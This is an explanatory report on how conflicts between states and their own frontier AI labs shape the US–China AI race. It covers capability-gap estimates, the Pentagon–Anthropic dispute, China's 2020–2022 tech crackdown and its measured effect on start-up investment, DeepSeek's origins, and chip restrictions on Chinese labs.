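# How conflict between states and their own frontier AI labs shapes international AI races

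## What it means for a state to be in conflict with its own AI lab

The governments of the United States and China both want their countries to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and depend on companies to achieve this, but both also use their powers against those companies. Between them, they have fined technology firms, shut them out of government work, told them which chips to buy and stopped their engineers from going abroad. Government–lab conflict occurs when a state uses its powers against a lab's wishes in a way that leaves the lab worse off.

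A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Many frontier labs are also national champions, domestic companies on which a state relies for strength in a strategic industry, so a government that hurts one may be hurting its own prospects. In *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China*, Quartz asks whether the country can do so "when its own government attacks the American companies doing the racing". The answer depends on whether another company takes over the work that the targeted lab can no longer do, and whether that company is domestic or foreign.

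### The frontier in late 2026

The leading American labs are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their nearest Chinese competitors include Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Rankings change within weeks. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

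Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run the models themselves. The leading American labs keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to the models.

The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available private model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

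Other estimates are longer. The writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months in November, and Chris McGuire put it at six to eight in a July interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure measures scores, which are hard to convert into time. On Raschka's index, a lag of 93 days corresponds to a shortfall of about 8 percent. His method also leaves out closed Chinese models, which might be nearer the front, and unreleased American ones, which might be further ahead. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than three to nine months.

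### Why states treat it as a race

Governments want frontier AI for defence and intelligence, and they mostly buy it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. Chinese officials see the same products as a threat. ABC News reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude and GPT when he warned that AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

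Some writers expect advanced AI to give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across all levers of power, indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival government could believe in it anyway and take extreme action to prevent it. They also observe that companies, not the US government, currently have the strongest motive and ability to build such systems, but that foreign governments may not distinguish between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power. Foreign governments may therefore see a conflict between a state and one of its labs as a change in the state's own strength.

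An AI race is a competition in which each side's pace and caution depend on how close it thinks the other is. A government that believes it leads by three months will act on that belief even if it actually leads by nine. President Trump said in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", CIO Dive reported. His administration's later decisions show the effect on caution. In May 2026 he postponed the signing of an order on AI oversight because he feared that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, Newsday (2026) reported, though he signed an order less than two weeks later. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) quotes a Pentagon memorandum on outpacing China, with instructions to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers intend). In October,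 according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), the president turned down proposals for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Patell and Guest expect the country behind to face the same pressure, and its government might take growing risks to keep up.

### Where conflict begins

Plenty of government action towards labs falls outside the definition of conflict, including ordinary regulation that a lab accepts. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers choose whether to take part. In September, six companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's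 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as three instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies spend time and money on these measures, but agreed to them.

Compulsion is not a reliable sign of conflict either. President Biden's 2023 executive order made some information sharing with the government mandatory, according to NOTUS, but a lab that shares willingly is not in conflict with the state. It is harder to classify a company that signs a voluntary agreement because it fears what will follow a refusal. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company agreed out of fear, so any list of conflicts will probably miss some.

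A government that stops buying from a lab is, up to a point, behaving like any other customer. The newsletter Understanding AI took this view of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, arguing that if officials disliked the company's rules, they should cancel the contract and find another supplier. The University of Oxford comment also lists termination and a new competition for the contract among the options the Pentagon passed over. Conflict starts when the state does something no ordinary customer could do, such as forbidding third parties to use the lab's products in their government work.

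Nationalisation also differs from conflict, because it removes one of the two parties. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Light-Touch" world, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention, and a "US National Project", in which the government itself races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Conflict occurs between these two arrangements, when the state has begun to make demands but the lab still has owners and managers who can refuse, sue or leave. Barnett and Scher doubt that the light-touch arrangement can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. If they are right, such conflicts should become more common.

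The last exclusion, and the most troublesome in practice, is sanctions by one state on another state's firms. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese labs. Beijing wants those labs to buy domestic chips, and Wang says they face prohibitions from both governments. Only Beijing's prohibition is conflict between a government and its own labs. Washington wants the Chinese labs to fall behind, while Beijing wants them to win with Chinese hardware. But both prohibitions can leave a lab short of chips, so anyone measuring the damage has to work out how much each government caused.

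### What the two sides fight over

The most public of these disputes is over who decides how a model may be used. Labs write usage limits into their contracts to forbid uses that they think are too dangerous or for which current models are not reliable enough. Defence officials answer that a private supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military operations, especially while adversaries are moving quickly. Duffy, a strong critic of the Pentagon, partly agrees, writing in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries of AI in war.

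Selling to foreign customers brings in revenue and spreads a lab's technology, but it may also give an enemy a dangerous capability. Labs and states can also disagree about hardware, because a lab wants the fastest chips it can get, while the state wants a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Wang estimates that Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones, so a Chinese lab that uses domestic chips has to work with slower hardware now for a benefit that the state may not see until much later.

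States and labs can disagree over whether people and companies may leave the country. Founders and engineers may want to move to where chips, investors and colleagues are, while a government that helped educate and fund them stands to lose their know-how. The oldest dispute, which long predates AI, is over company size. A large company can pay for enormous data centres, but it can also crush competitors or become a centre of power in its own right. Wang counts a dozen American companies worth more than a trillion dollars and no Chinese ones, which he attributes partly to the Communist Party's distrust of capitalists.

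### The tools

| Tool | How it reaches the lab |
|---|---|
| Fine | Takes cash that could have paid for chips and staff, and leads investors to expect more penalties |
| Blocked share offering | Cuts the company off from public investors, as when Chinese regulators halted the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in 2020 |
| Exclusion from contracts | Ends government revenue; a supply-chain risk designation, a US finding that a supplier endangers government systems, also bars its products from those systems |
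| Export licence | Makes sales abroad wait for an official's permission, and a long wait can lose the customer |
| Purchasing guidance | Steers the lab towards hardware that officials prefer, often without a published rule |
| Exit ban | Stops a person from leaving the country, by formal or informal order, and so keeps that person's knowledge at home |
| Court-ordered sharing | Obliges a company to license or disclose technology, so that competitors can use what it alone had |

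Several of these tools work on people outside the lab, such as investors, contractors or possible recruits, whose reactions can hurt the lab more than the penalty does. A tool can also affect labs that no official has used it against. Wang writes that the leaders of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi cannot forget what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. An executive who keeps a company smaller or quieter for that reason gives something up, though no public record will show it.

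### Divided states and rival labs

"The state" against "the lab" is shorthand for a more mixed relationship. The Trump administration fell out with Anthropic but has also done a great deal for the AI industry. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation and security mentions a plan to remove burdensome regulation and an order to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a shift during 2026 from a relatively free hand for technology firms to a more "custodial stance". In Congress, Duffy notes, four senators from both parties with responsibility for defence urged the two sides to keep negotiating shortly before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic.

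China's leaders have called for both faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but these aims conflict whenever the faster chip is foreign. Ministries with different duties can weigh the aims differently, so one may encourage a lab's plans while another prohibits them.

The labs are not united either. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), three other leading labs were negotiating their own terms with the Pentagon in February 2026 while Anthropic was in dispute with it. OpenAI announced a deal soon after Anthropic's talks broke down. In July, twenty-five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never called for a ban. When one lab is in trouble, its rivals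 gain customers and perhaps staff. But the government's treatment of that lab also sets a precedent, and Duffy warns the companies that kept silent about Anthropic that the government will eventually use the same methods on them.

### Slowing and redistribution

Slowing means that the total rate of progress falls, even after counting gains elsewhere. Redistribution means that progress, people, money or customers move from the targeted lab to other firms, at home or abroad. Which of the two an observer finds depends on which firms and countries they count.

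A conflict can slow AI progress at the level of the lab, the country or the world. The lab has slowed if it improves its models more slowly than it would have without the conflict. The country's progress also includes the gains of domestic competitors, so if they pick up everything the lab lost, progress has been redistributed within the country but has not slowed. The world's progress includes foreign labs too, so a country can slow while the world does not if its engineers and customers have moved to labs abroad.

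Scores from October 2026 give a rough idea of how differently the loss of a lab's models can affect the lab, its country and the world. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. If Anthropic's models had vanished that day, the lab would have lost its entire score, the best score in the world would have dropped by three points, and the best American score would have dropped by about five, putting the United States behind China. This comparison uses one index on one day, and it leaves out how much OpenAI, Google or Moonshot would have gained from Anthropic's staff, chips and customers.

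Customers can switch labs quickly, and Duffy reports that several defence contractors began to do so within days of the Pentagon's announcement. A research team's shared experience is harder to transfer. The country can also lose more than the lab does if fear makes companies that officials have not acted against more cautious. The University of Oxford comment predicts such a "chilling effect" across the American industry.

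When a leading lab slows down, foreign labs may share some of the loss, though one would expect them only to gain. McGuire describes how Chinese companies query American models up to millions of times and train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Labs that do this have less to learn if the leader slows down.

Any such comparison can get the timing wrong. Duffy compares Washington's attack on Anthropic with five major Chinese releases in about a month, and argues that the designation made American AI riskier for defence contractors to use than Chinese open-weight models. The argument about incentives is sound, but the releases cannot be evidence for it, because the Chinese labs had trained those models before the Pentagon acted.

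## Money: what China's 2020–2022 crackdown did to investment

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns anything, so a lab needs a rich parent company, patient investors or a public share sale. Between late 2020 and early 2022, Chinese regulators disrupted all three sources. They stopped what would have been the world's largest share offering, fined the biggest internet companies and made them wary of investing in smaller ones. None of the targets was a frontier lab at the time, and most ran shopping, payment, delivery or ride-hailing services. But Alibaba and ByteDance now build large AI models, and Alibaba and Tencent finance other companies that do. Economists have also measured how investors responded, so the crackdown provides better evidence than most conflicts of how investment changes when a state acts against its own leading companies.

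### How the crackdown unfolded

The first target was Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba. In late October 2020, shortly before Ant was due to go public, its founder Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai attacking Chinese financial regulation. The speech infuriated senior leaders, according to *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022). On November 2 four regulators summoned Ma, and officials had Ant cancel the offering 48 hours before the shares were due to start trading.

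The regulators had a serious case against Ant, which arranged loans jointly with partner banks and, they worried, had too little of its own money at risk. On the day of Ma's summons, they published draft rules that would have made such lenders supply at least 30 percent of each jointly funded loan. Ant had called itself a technology firm, which kept it under lighter rules. Zhang traces the cancellation to the longer quarrel over whether Ant was a technology firm or a financial institution, though many Western newspapers described it as punishment for the speech.

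About a week later the antitrust authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, published draft guidelines for internet platforms. The final Platform Guidelines, which took effect on February 7, 2021, restricted exclusive deals, discriminatory pricing, platforms favouring their own products, and acquisitions, including minority stakes in start-ups. In April the authority fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for exclusive dealing, or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, as Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021) reported. Bloomberg's *China fines Alibaba record US$2.8B after monopoly probe* (2021) put the fine at about 12 percent of a year's net income and three times the previous record. Alibaba thanked the regulators. Chinese firms can challenge their regulators in court but rarely do, so such thanks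 are weak evidence that a company accepts a rule.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, pursued the ride-hailing company Didi over data. It had reportedly urged Didi to complete a security review before listing in New York. Didi listed anyway, and two days later, on July 2, 2021, the agency announced an investigation. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and soon required companies holding large amounts of data to pass a security review before listing abroad. According to figures Zhang cites, Chinese technology companies had by July lost more than $800 billion of market value since their February peak, nearly 300 times Alibaba's fine.

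The platforms also reduced their own investments. In December 2021 Tencent handed most of its stake in the online retailer JD.com to its own shareholders. The shares were worth about $16.4 billion, and the transfer reduced Tencent's holding from around 17 percent to 2.3 percent (Yu and Murdoch, 2021). JD.com lost a powerful shareholder, but the transfer took no cash out of the company. There are two explanations for the decision, which may both be true. Tencent's *Declaration of Interim Dividend by Way of Distribution in Specie* (2021) gives a commercial reason: the company backs businesses while they are developing and leaves once they can pay for their own growth. Caixin's *Tencent to Hand $16 Billion Stake in JD.com to Its Shareholders* (2021) cites a source close to Tencent who said the decision was, to a certain extent, an attempt to avoid future risks.

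ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dissolved its central investment team in January 2022. Business Recorder's *TikTok owner ByteDance cuts investment team amid China crackdown* (2022) reports that employees and others familiar with the matter blamed the crackdown, while the company said a review had found investments with "low synergies". Global Times summarised reports circulating at the time that platforms with more than 100 million users or 10 billion yuan in revenue would need approval before investing or raising money. The Cyberspace Administration denied having issued such a rule, but a company that had heard the rumour and just seen Didi punished might have cut back anyway.

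The easing came in stages. On April 29, 2022, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, promised to complete the "special rectification" of the platform economy and support its development. Lincoln Daily News' *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy* describes the promise as an attempt to revive growth. New limits on livestreaming followed within days, and MERICS's *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral* warned against expecting a return to laissez-faire. In July 2023, regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan and Tencent's payments business 2.99 billion. *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) took the fines as the end of the campaign. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that, according to the securities regulator, platforms had by then fixed most of the problems in their financial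 businesses. Analysts saw President Xi Jinping's meeting with Ma and other entrepreneurs in February 2025 as a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, although Fortune (2025) noted that it had actually ended years earlier.

Antitrust enforcement has continued at a slower pace. In July 2026 the regulator imposed a 5.179 billion yuan penalty on the travel company Trip.com for abusing its dominance in hotel bookings, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026).

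### Why enforcement swings from lax to harsh

Zhang attributes the suddenness of the campaign to China's top leaders learning of problems late. They have great power but little specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to agencies. Officials in those agencies depend on their superiors for promotion, so they take a personal risk if they propose restraining internet companies while the leadership is promoting them as a source of growth. The companies also lobby the leadership and play agencies off against each other. Censorship muffles complaints from merchants, drivers and customers until the complaints become severe.

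Once officials decide to act, their incentives reverse. Each agency can show loyalty and expand its powers by being strict, and courts rarely stop it from going too far. Zhang calls this the HAPPY model, after its five elements: a hierarchical process, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms and a public that must "yelp" to be heard. She also applies it to China's early handling of Covid-19, when local officials withheld warnings for weeks before the central government imposed drastic measures.

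The model fits the sequence well. The central bank, the antitrust authority and the internet regulator had tolerated the platforms for years, then all took major action within nine months. The model is less useful for predicting when a swing will come. It also does not rule out simpler motives, because agencies would have behaved in much the same way under them. Some Western commentators thought the Party wanted more control over private companies, and others suspected factional conflict.

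Whatever caused the last swing in regulation, investors have to worry about the next one. Zhang warned in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, The Strategist's interview about her 2024 book, that lax treatment of AI today "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". An investor who believes this will demand a higher return from any Chinese company that might grow large enough to attract regulators' attention, even while regulators are friendly.

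### What other investors did

Chinese officials argued that disciplining the platforms would give smaller companies more room to grow. Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu tested this claim with data on start-ups and their funding. This report cites their working paper, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, which sets out the method in full. *Management Science* later published a revised version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*.

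A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the guidelines with the effects of everything else that changed in 2021. Difference-in-differences addresses this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The unaffected group's change is used to estimate how the affected group would have changed without the policy. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

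Rong and colleagues sorted Chinese start-ups into 168 industries. They counted an industry as exposed if one of six platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com) had its main business or a subsidiary there, or had invested in one of the industry's larger companies. That gave 41 exposed industries, including e-commerce, games, payments and ride-hailing, and 127 others. The study covers February 2020 to January 2022, twelve months on each side of the guidelines. It excludes the platforms' own investments, because the guidelines restricted those directly and the researchers wanted to know whether others would invest in their place.

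| Average per industry per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives the raw effect. For investments it is −0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69 per industry per month, and for new firms −3.01 − (−1.91) = −1.10. The main estimates come from a regression that also allows for each industry's usual level of activity and for conditions common to each month:

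ln(1 + investments) = β × (exposed × after) + industry effect + month effect + error

Here "exposed" is 1 for the 41 industries and "after" is 1 from February 2021, so β measures the additional change in exposed industries once the guidelines applied. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary for general readers by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, gives the published results: monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent and the number of new firms by 17.37 percent, relative to the other industries. The working paper gave 26.73 and 18.72 percent, mostly because it read β directly as a percentage. Converting its logarithms properly gives about 23.5 and 17.1 percent.

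Most of the decline came from seed and other early funding, which the paper attributes to uncertainty. The guidelines constrained only the largest companies, but founders could no longer tell which ways of growing would still be legal once their company became big, and early investors make money only if a company becomes big. Founders also adapted, and new firms in the exposed industries were less likely than before to resemble the large platforms.

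The working paper's checks are fairly reassuring. The two groups of industries showed no significant difference in the five months before the guidelines. When the authors repeated the analysis 500 times with 41 randomly chosen industries in place of the exposed ones, the average effect was close to zero. Comparing the exposed industries with only the most similar unexposed ones gave nearly the same result as the full sample. Counting deals instead of participating investors reduces the investment gap to about 17 percent, while a model designed for counts raises it to about 34 percent. Three of the four authors have recently consulted or done sponsored research for technology companies, including Ant, Tencent and ByteDance, so an independent replication would be useful.

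### What the comparison cannot show

The 22.66 percent figure measures how far investment in the exposed industries fell relative to other industries, not how much investment fell overall. Investment in the exposed industries dropped only slightly, and Rong and colleagues find the drop statistically insignificant. Most of the gap opened because investment in the other industries rose by more than a third. Multiplying the averages in the table by the number of industries gives a total of roughly 630 investments a month before the guidelines and 780 after, an increase of about a quarter in the harshest year of the crackdown.

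That pattern could mean that investment shifted between industries, but the method cannot confirm this and would exaggerate the damage if it happened. Suppose an investor backed an industrial software company instead of a shopping app. The exposed group would lose one investment and the comparison group would gain one, so a single move would widen the gap between them by two. The paper reports no sign that investors took their capital abroad, but its comparison cannot show how much went to other Chinese industries.

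The sample makes it harder to tell whether money leaving the consumer internet went to industries that the government favoured. The authors removed 16 industries favoured under "Made in China 2025", the government's plan for advanced manufacturing, because state support would have distorted the comparison. The plan covers chips, robots and new information technology, which are the first places to look for that money. Adding the 16 industries back hardly changes the estimate, but the estimate measures only a gap between groups and does not trace money from one to the other. It also counts each investment equally, whatever its size, so a small seed round counts as much as a large round for a chip factory. None of the 41 exposed industries is an AI category, so any AI start-ups in the data were in the comparison group or among the removed industries.

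The policy did not begin as abruptly as the study's design requires. Rong and colleagues stress the lack of warning before February 2021, but the draft guidelines had been public since November, and regulators had by then stopped Ant's offering. Funding rounds take months to negotiate, so some of the deals missing in February and March probably failed because of what happened to Ant. The estimate is therefore better read as the effect of the early campaign as a whole than of the guidelines alone.

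The baseline year was also unusual because it coincided with the first year of the pandemic, when people stuck at home used online classes, games and deliveries more. Part of the later weakness in those industries could have been a return to normal. Twelve months is also a short time to judge a competition policy, since new rivals may need years to take advantage of a weakened incumbent. In her 2024 interview for The Strategist, Zhang thought the crackdown had failed to bring in new competitors and had entrenched the existing ones. In 2022 she had been more hopeful, writing that it seemed to have restored some balance between innovation and regulation.

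### The boom of 2021 and the fall of 2022

National totals support the view that investors moved their money to other sectors before they cut back. The data firm Preqin counted about $131 billion of venture investment in China in 2021, a record and about 50% more than in 2020. Much of the growth was in chips, biotechnology and robotics, and chip start-ups alone raised nearly $9 billion. The state wanted investment to shift this way. In December 2020 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had criticised technology companies for fighting over online grocery sales instead of advancing science. In The Strategist, Zhang says that the crackdown allowed the state to steer both private and state-backed investors towards "hard tech".

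Private equity and venture capital investment in China fell 36 percent, from 1.42 trillion yuan in 2021 to 908 billion in 2022, according to the Beijing research firm Zero2IPO. Venture funding worldwide fell by about 35 percent in the same year, according to the data firm Crunchbase, as interest rates rose and technology shares slumped. China's decline was therefore about what one would have expected of a country without a crackdown.

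China also had its own troubles in 2022. Shanghai, its financial centre, was in lockdown in April and May. The property slump, which had begun in 2021 after the government restricted developers' borrowing, reduced household wealth and the land sales that local governments relied on, including for their investment funds. American regulators were threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. Lincoln Daily News reported that this threat had pushed more fund managers to sell and worsened the prospects for new listings. In October, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

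Most of these shocks came after January 2022, when Rong and colleagues' data end, so they cannot explain the 2021 gap. The main exception is Beijing's ban on for-profit tutoring in July 2021, which hit several exposed industries. Rong and colleagues dropped six education industries and found nearly the same effect on investment. They also shortened the period to six months on either side of the guidelines, which excludes almost everything that followed the tutoring ban, and the gap grew to about 28 percent. The crackdown is therefore the most likely cause of the relative decline in consumer internet start-ups in 2021. Nobody has measured how much it contributed to the general decline in 2022, and given the worldwide fall, its contribution may well be small.

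The crackdown and the American measures also made each other's effects worse. China's punishment of Didi made listing in New York riskier at the same time as Washington's measures did. Venture funds eventually need to sell their shares, and for a few years Chinese companies with foreign investors could offer them fewer ways to do so.

### Research inside the platforms

A company under pressure can protect its research by cutting other spending, or it can spend more on research to please the government. Zhang saw the second response among Chinese technology firms, which she says aligned their plans with the leadership's agenda to protect themselves. Her examples include Alibaba's pledges of $1 billion for developers and start-ups and $28 billion for cloud computing, and the $10 billion Meituan raised for delivery robots and self-driving vehicles. However, Alibaba announced the $28 billion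 pledge in April 2020, six months before Ma's speech, which weakens the case.

Alibaba's reported research spending did not surge. Its product development expenses, which cover most of its research and engineering, were 57.2 billion yuan in the year to March 2021 and 55.5 billion the following year. They were 52.3 billion in the year to March 2024 and returned to 57.2 billion a year later. Revenue kept growing, so the share spent on product development fell from 8 percent to under 6 between 2021 and 2024. These figures overstate the decline because they include share-based pay, which dropped steeply after the first year. Spending on everything else may have held steady or risen. Still, with revenue growing and large language models becoming important, Alibaba might have been expected to increase its research budget noticeably, but the budget did not grow until after the crackdown. Competition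 from newer shopping platforms was also reducing Alibaba's profits, so regulators may be only partly responsible.

### Did pressure on trading funds create DeepSeek?

The best-known story of redistribution in Chinese AI is about DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares with machine-learning models. In the popular version, Beijing's hostility to such quantitative funds pushed Liang from finance into AI, so regulators accidentally created one of China's best labs.

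High-Flyer bought its chips before the main restrictions on quantitative trading, so those restrictions can't explain the purchases. It built its first large computing cluster, with about 1,100 graphics processors, in 2019 and 2020, and began its second, with around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, in 2021. It announced its move into general AI research in April 2023 and set up DeepSeek as a company that July. Stock exchanges introduced reporting requirements for automated trading that autumn. Officials became much harsher in February 2024, when they suspended another large fund, Lingjun, from trading for three days after heavy sales. Broader rules took effect that October.

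Regulators had put some pressure on quantitative funds earlier. In September 2021 Yi Huiman, then head of the securities regulator, warned publicly that quantitative trading could amplify market swings, and that autumn regulators began collecting more data from the funds. But High-Flyer was already investing heavily in computing by then.

High-Flyer's trading losses are a better candidate explanation. Its assets passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, and that December it apologised to clients for its worst run of losses so far. It had stopped taking new money, and its assets later shrank. A fund with less money to manage and thousands of powerful chips has an obvious reason to look for other uses for the chips. But the losses came from the market and the fund's own models, so this would be a change in business strategy rather than a conflict with the state.

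Liang gave a different account in a 2023 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. He said that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do, and that the firm had been accumulating processors for years, from about 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He also said that venture investors were a poor fit because they wanted to sell their shares quickly, while DeepSeek wanted to do research. A founder has reasons to prefer this account to one about losses or regulators, but the purchases are on record and began before losses or regulators could have motivated them.

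The later rules may still have influenced DeepSeek. They made quantitative trading less attractive in 2024, when the lab was developing the models that made it famous, so Liang may have given DeepSeek more of his time. They could equally have hurt the lab, because High-Flyer's trading profits were funding its research. In a second 36Kr interview that July, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The evidence suggests that DeepSeek would have existed without any pressure on quantitative funds.

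### Who paid for the other labs

DeepSeek started with its founder's money, but most of China's other leading AI start-ups raised theirs from outside investors after 2022. The companies that regulators had just disciplined were among the largest of these investors. Alibaba put about $800 million into Moonshot AI for roughly 36 percent of the company, according to Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024. It also led a round of at least $600 million for MiniMax in March 2024. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said in October 2023 that it had raised more than 2.5 billion yuan that year from investors including Alibaba, Ant, Tencent and Meituan. Alibaba and Tencent also joined a $300 million round for Baichuan.

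The platforms' exact share is hard to calculate, because start-ups usually announce the total raised and the list of investors but not how much each one invested. Alibaba's $800 million made up most of what Moonshot had raised by early 2024. Zhipu raised money from the platforms but also from venture firms and, increasingly, city government funds.

The platforms withdrew for about two years and returned when the government wanted AI companies funded, so the crackdown did not replace them with a new class of AI investor. By the time they returned, government-backed funds had acquired small "golden shares" in some of their key subsidiaries, which Zhang writes in The Strategist gave officials more control over business decisions. It is uncertain whether the platforms' absence slowed China's progress in AI. Moonshot and Baichuan were both founded in 2023, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had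 shown investors what large language models could do, and Tencent might not have backed such companies in 2021 even without the crackdown.

China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026) reports that in September 2026 regulators were investigating Alibaba's travel-booking business, a Meituan unit and two other companies for unfair competition. At the same time, Alibaba was planning to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat AI, a start-up less than a year old that builds training environments and tests for AI models, and Tencent was expected to join. In January 2022, by contrast, ByteDance closed its investment team amid rumours of an unpublished rule. Investors seem to have learned to treat ordinary antitrust cases as routine and to fear only the campaigns that Zhang describes, in which every agency acts at once.

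## Chips: when the state decides what hardware its labs may use

Chinese labs cannot buy the chips they want, even when they have enough money. The US government bars the best American processors from China, and the Chinese government has restricted purchases of some that the US allows.

### Why training needs so many chips

Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters over trillions of tokens (fragments of words). Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A common estimate of the work in a training run is:

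operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the training took 50,000 Chinese chips about 33 days.

At every step of training, the chips calculate changes to the model's parameters and have to exchange the results, so one slow or broken computer can delay thousands of others. According to the research group Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale they spend more of their time waiting for data. Inference is easier to divide among independent copies of the model, and its speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

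Chinese chips are therefore weaker at training than at inference. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of three to five Huawei chips and the training work of eight to ten. By his estimate, 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in five days. The main run may account for only a fifth of a project's computing, because researchers first test designs on smaller models, and slow chips delay those experiments too.

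Software widens the difference. Leading labs have used Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, for years. Epoch AI describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

### The lab's case and the state's case

A lab that trains on slower chips releases its models later, which gives its competitors time to get ahead. The lab also pays for the time its engineers spend finding bugs in Huawei's software, although all of Huawei's other customers benefit from that work.

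Each lab would like the others to debug Chinese chips, so if all of them are free to choose Nvidia, those chips may never get the demanding work that would improve them. This is an argument for the state to intervene. The state also has good reason to distrust American supply. Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes 2019 as the year many Chinese technology companies realised that a single chip or supply chain could suddenly become an impassable barrier.

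### DeepSeek and the missing R2

The best-known example of state pressure over chips setting back a lab is DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* summarises the Financial Times' account. After R1 came out, officials urged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. R2 had been expected in May 2025 and had still not appeared in mid-August.

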